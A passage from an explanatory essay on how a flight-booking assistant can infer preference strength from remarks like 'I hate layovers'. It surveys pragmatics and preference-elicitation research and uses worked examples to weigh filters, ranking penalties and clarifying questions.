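Here *θ* is the set of weights, and *w* is how much the current choice matters to the speaker, which the researchers set at 0.5. In the action part, the customer has the best available flight in mind and picks words that would lead a listener to choose it. In the reward part, the customer describes their tastes directly, whatever flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues trained both parts on the game data, using BERT, an early language model. To estimate how likely a customer was to say something, the model compared it with a fixed set of short utterances from other games. It first treated all possible weights as equally likely, then updated those probabilities after every round.

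The researchers tested the inferred weights on 1,000 randomly generated sets of three flights that the customer had never described. They checked how often the inferred weights and the true weights gave the highest score to the same flight. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

| What the model used | Accuracy on unseen flights |
|---|---|
| Action part only | 52.8% |
| Reward part only | 57.8% |
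| Both parts | 59.1% |

For comparison, a program that knew three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the other five scored 60.2%.

Most of the improvement over the action-only model came from treating the words as a description of the customer's tastes. Adding the action part gained only another 1.3 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant. Descriptions were most useful early in a game, which is the stage an assistant is always at in a one-off booking like the one to Lisbon. Later in the game they added less, because customers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features.

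Lin and colleagues also tested whether it helps to consider what else the speaker could have said. They built two versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without estimating how likely the customer was to choose those words over others. These scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the comparison is with the full model or only its reward part, so the loss is between about four and six points. This drop is direct evidence for the central idea of RSA in a booking task, though it comes from one small data set and a language model that is now very old.

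The game also suited the method. The customers had exact preferences, knew they were supposed to teach the assistant, and appeared in the test data only if they had communicated well. They had no reason to complain about a feature they didn't want the assistant to consider. A weighted sum also represents "nonstop only" poorly, because a big enough saving can outweigh a stop unless the customer cares only about stops.

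### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods in the Lisbon table are guesses, and a working assistant would need to estimate them from data. FlightPref could do this because the researchers knew every customer's true preferences. A travel company knows only what people typed and bought, and someone who bought S may have wanted a nonstop flight but been unable to afford it.

Later researchers have mostly turned to language models. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) models a speaker who has a goal, plans how to reach it, and mentions only a short, important part of the plan. A language model estimates how likely the speaker would be to express that part in particular words. This method combines the two approaches, using planning to explain why someone would speak and probability to compare the explanations. It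 can also handle much more varied language than a fixed set of phrases allows.

This approach can fail because a language model may be wrong about what people would say. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared how well models judge whether wording is appropriate, as listeners, with how well they produce appropriate wording, as speakers. Many were better listeners than speakers, so an assistant that asks a model "What would a person who needs a nonstop flight say?" may be relying on the model's weaker ability.

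*QuickLAP* (2025), which learns preferences from people supervising a semi-autonomous agent, avoids that question because it treats specifying how people produce free-form remarks as infeasible. Instead, it asks a language model which features a remark concerns, in which direction and by how much the person's preferences should shift, and how confident the model is. It then uses the answer as a noisy measurement and combines it with other evidence. For "I hate layovers", this would be much easier than estimating the probability of those exact words. But it gives up RSA's explicit comparison with "Nonstop only", so the language model has to consider that alternative by itself.

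### Whether people choose their words this way

RSA has done well in laboratory experiments on expressions such as "some" and "not all", but *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to apply it to ordinary conversation, and identifies the assumption that speakers cooperate as RSA's most limiting idealisation. That assumption is fairly safe in a booking, since few users try to mislead an assistant about which flights they like. A bigger problem is that users may not choose their words carefully.

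Human listeners make allowances for non-native speakers. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker looked in a refrigerator and said that there were bananas and apples, without mentioning the pears. When participants explained the omission in writing, they attributed it to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one. Similarly, a user who is booking in her second language may say "I hate layovers" because she can't think of the word "nonstop". If the probability of her saying this when she needed a nonstop flight were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the posterior for "nonstop only" would rise from 0.21 to 0.34. An assistant that used the same likelihoods for everyone would underestimate the probability that she needs a nonstop flight.

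The basic RSA model also has to be changed to handle exaggeration, because its speaker says only true things. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) explains that models of non-literal language do this by changing the speaker's goal. For instance, a speaker might want to convey annoyance, even if "hate" is too strong a word. The formula can include such goals, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

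A user may also be undecided, like several of the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed. The Lisbon table has no row for undecided users. Adding one would require a prior for being undecided and an estimate of how undecided people talk. Without that row, the calculation divides all the probability among three settled preferences, none of which the user may have, so the result looks more certain than it should.

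### Leaving the inference to a language model

An assistant built on a language model can skip the explicit calculation and ask the model what the user meant, and it may lose little by doing so when interpreting a single remark. The main evidence is *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which uses a party game where a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites and a listener guesses the number. For example, "early winter" was a clue for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and human listeners guessed 76 on average. The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues and gave the same clues to language models. The best models were nearly as accurate as people, and adding an RSA calculation brought no significant improvement. The calculation did help when the models had to produce the clues.

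The models' guesses varied less than people's. A model might therefore choose "strong dislike" as the most likely reading of "I hate layovers", as most people would, but assign it too high a probability. This matters if the assistant uses that probability to decide whether to act on the reading or ask the user what they meant. *PragReST* (2026) tries to improve the models' own reasoning by training them to consider what a speaker could have said instead.

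Language models have found it harder to combine several pieces of evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simplified the flight game of Lin and colleagues by removing the remarks, leaving the assistant to learn only from the user's choices of flight. After five rounds with simulated users, eight language models with no training for the task predicted the best of three flights 37% to 58% of the time. People playing the assistant scored 47%, and a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly scored 81%. Most of the models improved little after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. In the Lisbon booking, that assumption would put L first despite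 its nine-hour stop.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the exact program, including its early mistakes. The models' accuracy rose to between 68% and 76%, whereas training on the correct answers raised it only to between 53% and 62%. Imitating a program as it learned seems to have taught the models something about how to learn. With 500 human users, the trained models did better than the program they had imitated. People didn't always choose the flights their stated preferences implied, and the models handled this inconsistency better.

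Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside one of these models. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity. When they transferred these estimates into the version trained on correct answers, its recommendations moved only part of the way towards those of the exact program. The imitation training therefore seems to have improved both the model's estimates and its use of them.

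Newer models may not need special training for the arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior, the likelihoods and a series of results from invented protein experiments. When models had to answer immediately, they updated their probabilities badly, but with reasoning switched on, recent models came very close to the exact posteriors in the simpler version of the task. These models could presumably fill in the last column of the Lisbon table if given the priors and likelihoods, but in a real booking they would also have to estimate those numbers.

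Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities can be inconsistent if a developer collects them in separate chats. In most of their separate-chat tests, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. So an assistant should ask for the probabilities of "nonstop only", "strong dislike" and "mere complaint" in the same chat.

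The assistant may also do better if it estimates those probabilities first and ranks the flights in a separate step. Qiu and colleagues similarly asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the user cared about each feature, then calculated the recommendation from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a flight directly.

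## Choosing between a filter, a ranking penalty and no change

A flight search accepts only conditions and numbers. If the assistant reads "I hate layovers" as a strong dislike, it has to express that as a filter or a ranking penalty, or leave the search unchanged.

One way to do this is to put everything in dollars. The assistant starts with the fare, adds $20 for each hour of waiting between flights, and adds a penalty *p* for each stop:

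total = fare + $20 × hours of waiting + *p* × number of stops

The flight with the lowest total goes first. The $20 is an invention, like the fares.

| Penalty per stop | N | S | L | First in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $640 | $460 | $490 | S |
| $100 | $640 | $560 | $590 | S |
| $200 | $640 | $660 | $690 | N |

Without a penalty, S comes to $180 less than N. A user should take N if she would pay more than $180 to avoid a stop, and S if she would pay less. The assistant only needs to know whether her figure is above or below $180. If she would pay $50, an assistant that ignored her remark would still correctly put S first, provided it already counted the cost of waiting. An assistant that sorted by fare alone would put L first.

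The penalty per stop can't change the order of S and L, because each has one stop. Their order depends on the hourly rate, and S stays ahead as long as that rate is above $16. So if she meant "no long layover", the assistant should raise the hourly rate and leave *p* unchanged. At $40 an hour with no penalty per stop, the totals are $640 for N, $490 for S and $670 for L, which puts S first and L last.

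A nonstop filter hides S whether or not the user would pay the extra $180 for N. If she would pay only $100 to avoid a stop, N is $80 worse for her than S, and she never finds out. If she would pay $200, N is better for her by only $20, and she can't see how close the choice was. A wrong ranking penalty does less damage because she can still choose S. For example, an assistant that assumed she would pay $200 when she would pay only $100 would list N first and S second.

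But a filter is the right choice for someone who would rather stay home than change planes. With a $200 penalty, a $30 fare cut would move S back to the top of the list, though no fare cut should do that for her.

### How much the remark leaves open

The formula above is a weighted sum, like the one in FlightPref. Decision theorists call this approach multi-attribute utility theory. Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues (1995), in *Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information*, applied it in PRACMA, a program that discusses used cars with a potential buyer. PRACMA keeps a probability for each of several possible weights. When a buyer says she is especially interested in reliability, the program raises the probability of the higher weights but doesn't pick one, because buyers with quite different weights could say the same thing.

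People who say they hate layovers must differ in the same way. One might pay $60 to avoid a stop and another $600. The posterior for the Lisbon booking gave "strong dislike" a probability of 0.69, but that reading includes both people who would pay more than $180 and people who would pay less. If half of them would pay more, the probability that N is the best flight is just over a half, counting "nonstop only" as well. If only a fifth would, the probability falls to about a third, and the assistant should put S first. The assistant can't tell from her words which fraction is closer to the truth.

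A travel company could estimate the share by showing people pairs of itineraries and varying the difference in fare, or by studying bookings where the customer saw both kinds of flight. It would need the spread as well as the average, because an average of $150 might mean that nearly everyone would pay about $150, or that most people would pay $50 and a few $600. The figure probably also depends on the trip, since a parent with two small children has more to lose from a missed connection than a student does, and an employee may not care about a fare someone else is paying.

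The user's own choices narrow the range faster. If she sees all three flights and picks S, her penalty is below $180, assuming that $20 an hour is about right; if she picks N, it is above. Her reaction to S is informative because its lower fare counts for it and its stop counts against it. Jameson and colleagues make the same point about horsepower, which makes a car sportier but worse for the environment, so one comment from the buyer can be evidence about both weights. Thompson (2004), in *Adaptive Dialogue Systems*, describes an interactive travel assistant that proposed candidates and used the traveller's responses to infer weights on attributes such as price and travel time.

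### Reading strength from the wording and the moment

Before the user has chosen anything, the assistant has only her words and the point in the conversation at which she said them. In 1994 Stephanie Elzer, Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Sandra Carberry described a program that used both to work out students' preferences while advising them on university courses. Carberry and colleagues set out the framework again in 1999. Wärnestål, Degerstedt and Jönsson (2007), in *PCQL*, summarise the later version, which distinguishes three types of utterance (the film examples are theirs):

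- **Direct:** "I like Bruce Willis."
- **Indirect:** a preference that comes out in a question, such as "What thrillers are there?"
- **Hedged:** "I might like *Pulp Fiction*."

It also distinguishes four circumstances. The user may be rejecting a proposal, answering a question, volunteering a preference, or volunteering background. The type and the circumstance together determine the strength of the preference, with six degrees for likes and six for dislikes. A direct statement from a user who is rejecting a proposal gets −6, the strongest dislike. A like expressed indirectly during questions and answers gets a moderate 3.

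"I hate layovers" is direct. It would score −6 if the user said it in reply to the assistant's offer of L. In the Lisbon booking she volunteers it with her opening request, so it would presumably get a weaker score. That seems right, because a user who says it in reply to L is turning down a $310 fare, while a user who says it at the start gives up nothing. Still, the reply to L is mainly evidence about a nine-hour stop, and the scale can't record that she might feel differently about a 90-minute one.

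Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues*, show what the program then does with a strength. It multiplies each strength by how closely the option matches the preference, from 3 for an exact match down to 1 for a weak one, and adds up the results. In their example, a student is choosing between two computer science courses:

| What the student prefers | Strength | Match and points, CS601 | Match and points, CS621 |
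|---|---|---|---|
| Class between 10 am and 5 pm | 6 | 3, giving 18 | 1, giving 6 |
| Moderate difficulty | 2 | 2, giving 4 | 2, giving 4 |
| Heavy workload | 3 | 2, giving 6 | 3, giving 9 |
| Formal languages | 5 | 3, giving 15 | 2, giving 10 |
| Total, out of 48 | | 43 | 29 |

CS621 remains an option even though its 8 am meeting time conflicts with a preference of the greatest possible strength. So even the strongest preference works as a ranking penalty. A student with a job that ends at 9.30 would need a filter, and so would a user who meant "nonstop only". This may matter less than it seems, because according to Thompson the program used preferences when presenting an option, to judge whether a better alternative existed, rather than while searching.

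The points are also hard to relate to money. Suppose the user's preference for no stops has a strength of 5 and her preference for a low fare has a strength of 3. On fare, give L 3 for closeness, S 2 and N 1. If one stop counts as a fairly close match to none (2), the totals are N 18, S 16 and L 19, and L wins. If it counts as a weak match (1), they are N 18, S 11 and L 14, and N wins. A designer has to decide how close one stop is to none, and "I hate layovers" gives no basis for that decision. The dollar formula has the same uncertainty, but the designer can at least judge whether a particular *p* is believable.

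The program kept the strength of a preference separate from its confidence in that preference. Jameson and colleagues report that it gave each preference a confidence rating, along with the grounds for it, and left out any attribute with less than moderate confidence when predicting how a student would judge a course. Low confidence is also a sensible basis for making no change to search results. "My last trip was a nightmare" expresses a strong feeling, but the assistant shouldn't filter or re-rank flights while the cause is unknown. Jameson and colleagues add that leaving out doubtful attributes doesn't make the overall prediction reliable, since the user may care a great deal about something that hasn't come up.

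It is less clear how reliable the grades are. In the evaluation that Thompson describes, people judged the quality of the program's hypotheses and recommendations, but the evaluation didn't measure what happened in real use. The general ordering is plausible, but a developer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a 4 and a 5.

Timing also matters because users may not settle their preferences until they see the options. In recorded conversations between people choosing films, Wärnestål and colleagues found that people often stated preferences after looking at the search results. They also extended the 1999 scheme to cover comparisons. A comparison such as "I'd rather pay more than change planes" is valuable to a flight assistant because it includes both sides of the trade-off, though not how much more the user would pay.

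### Firm refusals and mild dislikes

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 tasks in which an agent plans a trip within China for a group of travellers played by language models. Each traveller has a hidden table of preferences in four tiers of strength. The tier determines both how the traveller talks about a preference and how that preference affects the score of the final plan.

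| Tier | How the simulated traveller puts it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Must | "I must take a flight" | +2 if the plan satisfies it |
| Prefer | "If possible, I would prefer to fly" | +1 if the plan satisfies it |
| Avoid | Would rather not, but can live with it | −1 if the plan violates it |
| Reject | Absolutely not | −2 if the plan violates it |

For sights and food, the two strong tiers contain particular things, such as the Forbidden City or hotpot, while the two weak tiers contain broader categories, such as museums or fast food. Cheng and colleagues reason that people insist on or refuse a few specific things, and have more casual preferences about categories. If that is right, a remark's specificity is a clue to its strength. "I'm never changing planes at Heathrow again" names one airport, so a filter that removes Heathrow connections would probably be safe. "I hate layovers"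 covers a whole category, so it looks more like "avoid" than "reject".

This is only a clue, though. The benchmark doesn't use the same split for transport, where a traveller can refuse to fly at all, and an assistant might well treat layovers as more like transport than food. The researchers also designed the split themselves rather than finding it by listening to travellers, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, filled in the tables.

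The simulated travellers are also more consistent than real ones. Their tone always matches the preference's tier, so none of them says "hate" about something they would put up with for $200. After their opening message, they are not allowed to volunteer preferences, but they do object when a proposal conflicts with a strong one. An agent could therefore learn that an unprompted objection always signals a strong preference. Carberry and colleagues also gave objections the highest strength, but in this benchmark the connection holds because the researchers wrote it into the instructions.

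The scoring treats even a refusal as a ranking penalty. A plan that violates one refusal and satisfies one "must" gets the same score as a plan that does neither. This would be wrong for a user who has refused layovers outright, since no number of good restaurants would make up for a layover.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 64.0% of the travellers' preferences, and none of the other eight models tested identified more than 31%. Much of the gap probably reflects how well the models asked questions, since the travellers withheld most of their preferences until an agent questioned them. The figure is little help in judging over-constraint, because it measures only the share of true preferences that the agent found. An agent that also recorded refusals the travellers never made would get the same score, although its plans might be worse.

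### Preferences with conditions attached

Some constraints apply only under certain conditions. A user who says "No layovers if I fly overnight" is ruling out layovers only on overnight flights, and a single field for the number of stops can't store that condition.

Suppose S is the only one of the three flights that crosses the Atlantic by day. Her rule then removes L and keeps N and S. Setting the number of stops to zero would also remove S, which she never asked for. She hasn't said how she feels about a stop by day. A hearer might conclude that she doesn't mind one, since people often take "if" to mean "only if", but that is an implicature too, and she could cancel it by adding "and I'm not keen on them by day either." Until she says more, the assistant should give S whatever penalty for stops it would otherwise have used.

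*Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) describes how to extract conditions like this from a conversation. In one example, a speaker says "I want to go to the mall to eat something," which reveals that he wants to go to the mall *given that* he wants to eat. A slot-filling system records two separate wishes, to go to the mall and to eat, and might keep helping him get to the mall after he has had lunch.

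Their material came from Verbmobil, a collection of spontaneous conversations, many of them between people arranging to meet. The method works roughly as follows:

1. It starts from a conversation already divided into units, each with a label for its relation to an earlier one, such as answering it, explaining it, elaborating on it or correcting it.
2. It writes down the preferences that each unit expresses. "Shall we meet sometime in the next week?" counts as a preference for next week once the speaker follows it up by asking which days are good.
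3. It uses the labels to connect the preferences. In "I want wine. I want white wine", the second unit elaborates on the first, so the preference for white depends on the preference for wine. A correction replaces an earlier preference.
4. It adds facts about the subject, such as that Monday is not Tuesday, and builds the smallest consistent network of preferences.

The result is a conditional preference network, or CP-net, in which each preference may depend on others. One of their illustrations is a traveller going from Paris to Hong Kong. With ≻ for "is preferred to", his network reads:

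- day ≻ overnight
- if overnight: nonstop ≻ one stop
- if by day: one stop ≻ nonstop

No single value of *p* can represent this traveller, who prefers night flights without a stop and day flights with one. The search would need a positive penalty on stops for night flights and a negative penalty (a bonus) for day flights.

The method also separates what a speaker prefers from what they would accept. Someone who says "I am free on Thursday" can do Thursday but may not prefer it. Similarly, if the user said "I could do one stop", the assistant should remove any nonstop filter but keep the ranking penalty on stops.

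CP-nets rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them, and each preference holds only when everything else is equal. This is a serious limitation for the Lisbon booking, because N and S differ in both stops and fare. A network that records "nonstop is better than one stop" and "cheap is better than expensive", with no link between the two, doesn't determine which flight is better. To choose, the assistant needs an amount like the $180. Cadilhac and colleagues chose this kind of network because people seldom reveal exact amounts in conversation. The dollar formula is a better fit for "nonstop if the price is reasonable", since its penalty already weighs the stop against the fare.

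The researchers tested their rules on three new Verbmobil conversations with 75 units in total. They asked three judges unfamiliar with preference theory to mark the preferences in each unit and how those preferences changed.

| What the judges marked | Average agreement, rules and judges | Average agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences expressed in a unit | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| New or refined preferences | 91% | 92.7% |
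| Corrected preferences | 85.7% | 81% |

The rules agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. However, the result for corrections seems to rest on very few examples. Every pair of judges agreed on 71% or 86% of them, which is what five or six out of seven would give. The researchers had also not yet turned the rules into a program, which would have to work out the relations between units before it could apply the rules. *Preference Extraction From Negotiation Dialogues*, a related paper by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, did automate the extraction. Their system first finds the possible outcomes that people mention and then works out how the speaker ranks them.

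Arranging a meeting is also easier than booking a flight in that the options are days and times, which people name outright, and price doesn't affect whether someone is free on Thursday.

### When a filter leaves nothing

Suppose N sells out. A ranking penalty of $200 per stop still returns the other two flights. S is now first with $660, and L is second with $690. A nonstop filter returns an empty list. If the filter came from "I hate layovers", "No flights found" would be misleading, because the user asked for a flight to Lisbon and two are still on sale.

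People who plan things together usually modify a rejected proposal rather than drop it. In *Response Generation in Planning Dialogues*, Chu-Carroll and Carberry examined 3,377 turns of conversation about travel, freight trains and choosing a film. They found 133 cases in which one person rejected the other's proposal. In 128 of them, the two went on to modify the proposal, keeping the same aim and the constraints they had already discussed. They dropped it in the other five.

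In one of the travel conversations, a client asks about a Delta flight that leaves at 4.30 and arrives at 8.55. The agent says that it has sold out and offers another Delta flight, which leaves at 4.10, connects in Dallas and arrives at 8.40. This keeps the airline and roughly the same times but adds a connection. Many travellers would find it a good substitute, but a client who hated layovers might have preferred to leave in the morning.

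So the assistant has to choose which constraint to give up. Wärnestål, Degerstedt and Jönsson, in *Interview and Delivery*, took a rule from their film conversations. The system asks about general matters before specific ones, and if nothing matches, it offers to drop the user's preferences one at a time, starting with the answer to its latest question. For example, it says that no more films match and asks whether to ignore the user's preferences about directors. The rule works when the order of the questions reflects their importance. In the Lisbon booking, the user brought up layovers herself in her second sentence, so the order doesn't show how much they matter to her. It is better to start by relaxing an inferred preference before anything she requested.

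The assistant can use the cost formula to compare the alternatives. Suppose that N has seats the next day at the same fare, and that the user would pay $50 to avoid a day's delay. Tomorrow's N then comes to $690. At $200 per stop, today's S is still better at $660. At $250 per stop, S rises to $710 and waiting a day is better. If the user meant "nonstop only", the assistant should rule out S at any price and go straight to other dates or nearby airports.

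Sometimes the assistant can loosen a filter without dropping it. If the user had asked for no layover longer than an hour, S would exceed the limit by 30 minutes and L by eight hours. A filter would reject both, but Chu-Carroll and Carberry's points for closeness would favor S. Thompson suggests using the same idea in searches so that they can return near misses.

A user can also relax a constraint without changing her preferences. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two people who have agreed to meet in a particular week, find that their diaries clash, and conclude that the week won't work. The week is no longer an option, but they don't like it any less. Similarly, when a traveller in *GroupTravelBench* agrees to take the train after all, the benchmark records the concession in a second table and leaves the original preferences as they were. An assistant can do the same. If the user accepts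 S because N has sold out, she still hates layovers, so the penalty should still apply to any flight with two stops, and she will probably want to know if a seat on N comes free before she pays.

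## Deciding whether to act, state the assumption or ask

An assistant can rank flights on a guess, because the user will see the list and can ignore the ranking. Buying a ticket on a guess is riskier. Suppose all three flights are on sale again, and the user has given the assistant her card details and told it to book something. It can buy a ticket now, buy one and tell her what it is assuming, or ask her first.

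### Weighing a wrong guess against a question

The usual rule for this choice goes back to LookOut, an email program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook, described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step.) When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or drafted the appointment without asking.

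To choose among these, Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. He weighted each value by its probability, added up the results for each option, and had the program take the option with the highest total. The rule works equally well with losses, which are easier to express in dollars:

expected loss of an action = sum over all readings of (probability of the reading × loss if that reading is true)

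The probabilities for "I hate layovers" are the posteriors calculated earlier: 0.21 for "nonstop only", 0.69 for "strong dislike" and 0.10 for "mere complaint". The losses, like the fares, are invented.

| Action | Nonstop only (0.21) | Strong dislike (0.69) | Mere complaint (0.10) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy N | $0 | $80 | $180 | $73 |
| Buy S | $300 | $0 | $0 | $63 |
| Ask, then buy | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

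Counting waiting time at $20 an hour, N costs $180 more than S. If the assistant buys N, a user who was only complaining loses that $180, and a user who dislikes stops enough to pay $100 to avoid one loses $80. The $300 is the cost of getting out of a ticket for S, including the nuisance, for a user who won't change planes. The $5 covers the few seconds a question takes and the irritation it may cause. L is missing from the table because its nine-hour wait makes it $30 worse than S for anyone who would accept a stop.

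Asking is by far the best option. An assistant that acted on the most probable reading would buy S, and about one time in five the user would refuse to fly on it.

The decision to ask is also much less sensitive to the exact probabilities than the choice between N and S. If the user is booking in her second language and can't think of the word "nonstop", the posterior for "nonstop only" rises to 0.34, as in the earlier example. The expected loss from buying S then rises to $103, and the loss from buying N falls to $61. Changing one doubtful likelihood has made N a better purchase than S, but asking a $5 question is still better than buying either flight without asking. So an assistant with only rough probabilities can often be confident that it should ask, even when it can't tell which flight it should otherwise buy.

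### When the assistant should stop asking

Horvitz's rule produces two thresholds. The program should leave the user alone below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

The booking has a similar pair of thresholds, which are easiest to see if we leave out the "mere complaint" reading and consider only the other two. If *p* is the probability that the user will fly only nonstop, buying S without asking has an expected loss of $300 × *p*, which is less than the $5 cost of asking only if *p* is below about 2%. Buying N without asking has an expected loss of $80 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $5 only if *p* is above about 94%. Between those thresholds, the assistant should ask.

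The range shrinks as questions become more expensive. At $40 a question, the assistant should ask only if *p* is between about 13% and 50%. Above roughly $63 it should never ask, because the better of the two purchases never has a larger expected loss than that. This loss is greatest when *p* is about 21%, where the two purchases are equally bad. The posterior for "nonstop only" in the Lisbon user's booking happens to be about the same, so a question there is close to its most valuable.

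The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. A fare that the user can cancel without charge would reduce the loss from a wrong booking, provided she noticed the mistake in time.

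LookOut had default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A flight assistant could offer a similar setting, such as "Buy anything under $500 without asking." Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly also assumes something about the underlying values. For example, a developer who makes the assistant ask before every purchase assumes that saving time is never worth the risk of a wrong ticket. That may well be sensible, but someone who books the same commuter flight every Monday might disagree.

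### Showing a list instead

If the assistant is only preparing a list, it could put N first and write, "You said you hate layovers, so I've put the nonstop flight first. There's also a flight with a 90-minute stop for $430." If she would rather have S, she only has to read one more line. Even if reading that line costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, a $5 question would cost ten times as much as the mistake it prevents.

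The list can also replace a question. If the assistant had asked, "How strongly do you feel about layovers?", the user might have had no answer, but once she sees the fares, she can compare $640 with $430 and decide.

One of Horvitz's principles is to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user pick. Even a wrong guess usually left the user close to the right date. A ranked list of flights has the same advantage, because if the assistant guesses wrong, the right flight is usually still close by in the list.

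The advantage depends on the list being complete, so an assistant that acts on an uncertain inference without asking should use a ranking penalty rather than a filter. A note such as "I've hidden two flights with stops" would help the user correct a wrong filter, but she would still have to ask for the fares.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

When the assistant does need the user's agreement, it can confirm explicitly or implicitly. In explicit confirmation, it asks and waits for an answer, as in "Shall I look only at nonstop flights?" In implicit confirmation, it states the assumption and carries on, as in "Looking at nonstop flights. What day would you like to leave?" Spoken dialogue systems use both, partly to catch speech recognition errors such as a misheard destination.

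Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the assumption is right. When it is wrong, the user must notice it, realise that it matters, and interrupt a conversation that has already moved on, which some users won't do. A spoken assumption is also easier to miss than a written one because the user can't reread it later.

The Lisbon figures give a rough limit on how often users can miss a wrong assumption before asking becomes the better choice. Suppose the assistant says, "I'm booking the flight with a 90-minute stop," and pauses before it pays. If no user who needed a nonstop flight objected, the expected loss would be the full $63. If a fraction *q* of them failed to object, it would be about $63 × *q*, which is more than the $5 cost of an explicit question once *q* exceeds about 8%. So implicit confirmation is worth using for this purchase only if at least 92 of every 100 such users would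 speak up in time. A developer could measure the rate by planting wrong assumptions in test bookings and counting how many users correct them.

For a ranked list, it hardly matters how often users miss the explanation, because they can still see all three flights. Stating the assumption is therefore a good default in this case, and asking them to confirm it would waste their time.

LookOut made a similar distinction. When its confidence was high, an animated character announced that it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment, then displayed the result for the user to edit and save. When its confidence was lower, the character asked whether the user wanted one. Even when LookOut acted without asking, it produced only a draft. An assistant could likewise fill in the booking form for S and stop before payment.

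How an assistant interprets silence also matters. When a user didn't respond to a question from LookOut, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, treating the silence as a no. Implicit confirmation treats silence as agreement, which is harmless for the order of a list but dangerous for a payment, because the user may have stepped away.

Explicit confirmation can also fail, because users don't always answer the question. An assistant that forces a reply like the Communicator caller's "I'd prefer British Airways" into "yes" or "no" can still book the wrong flight. If the Lisbon user replies, "Well, how much is it?", she hasn't confirmed anything, and the assistant should tell her the fare and ask again.

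### Asking about the implicature

An assistant can ask for a missing value, such as the maximum number of stops, or it can ask about its own inference. In *Negotiating causal implicatures*, Benotti and Blackburn describe a dialogue manager, the part of a system that selects what to say or do next, that takes the second approach in conversations that mix talk with physical action. The implicatures it handles depend on Grice's maxim of Relation and on what an action requires or brings about. The program uses them to choose its next physical act and to produce clarifications that reflect those causal connections.

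When a user says "I hate layovers" and "book something", the assistant needs to settle what the first remark rules out before booking. It could ask, "You said you hate layovers. Would you turn down a 90-minute one if it saved you $210?" This makes the reason for the question clear, whereas "Maximum number of stops?" leaves it out and sounds like a form.

The second version shows the user both the inference and the purchase that depends on it, so she can correct either. She might reply that the remark was about overnight waits, which would cancel the broad reading and supply a narrower one. If the assistant had asked only for a number, she would probably have answered "one", which would not have shown how long a stop she would accept.

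"Negotiating" is a useful word for this because the user can cancel part of an implicature and keep the rest, and the assistant may need another turn to find out what remains. "A short one's fine" removes the nonstop filter but doesn't settle whether a 90-minute layover is short. If she has already seen the fares, the assistant can put S first and let her object.

### What makes a question worth its cost

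A question is valuable only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Before it buys a ticket for the Lisbon user, the assistant could ask either of these:

- "Are you just grumbling about layovers?"
- "Would you take a flight with one short stop?"

The first question asks directly what her remark meant. If she says yes, the assistant buys S. If she says no, "nonstop only" and "strong dislike" both remain possible, and buying N becomes slightly better than buying S. Averaged over her possible answers, the expected loss falls from $63 to about $55, so the question saves less than $8 and costs $5.

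The second question removes the whole $63. If she says no, the assistant buys N, and if she says yes, it buys S. The assistant doesn't learn whether she has a strong dislike or was only complaining, but in this example both lead to the same flight.

A real user may differ from the one in the example. Someone who would accept a stop might still pay $200 to avoid one, in which case N suits her better by $20. So it is better to include the fares in the question: "Nonstop is $640, or $430 with a 90-minute stop. Which would you like?" She can answer that without explaining her feelings about airports, even if she had no preference beforehand.

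How disruptive a question is depends on when the assistant asks it. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long people spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. People preferred a longer delay for longer messages, though the delay didn't grow in proportion to length. LookOut used this to avoid offering help while the user was still reading. A flight assistant that asks about stops before fetching any fares also asks too early, because the user has nothing yet to base her answer on. If it waits until she is about to approve the payment, the question hardly interrupts her, because she has to stop and check the booking anyway.

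The effort of answering questions also adds up. If an assistant asks about stops, seats, bags, insurance and airport transfers, the user may stop reading by the fourth question. If she mentioned a bad knee as well as layovers, the assistant should probably ask only about the flight and put an aisle seat in the draft booking, where she can change it with one click.

### How language models choose

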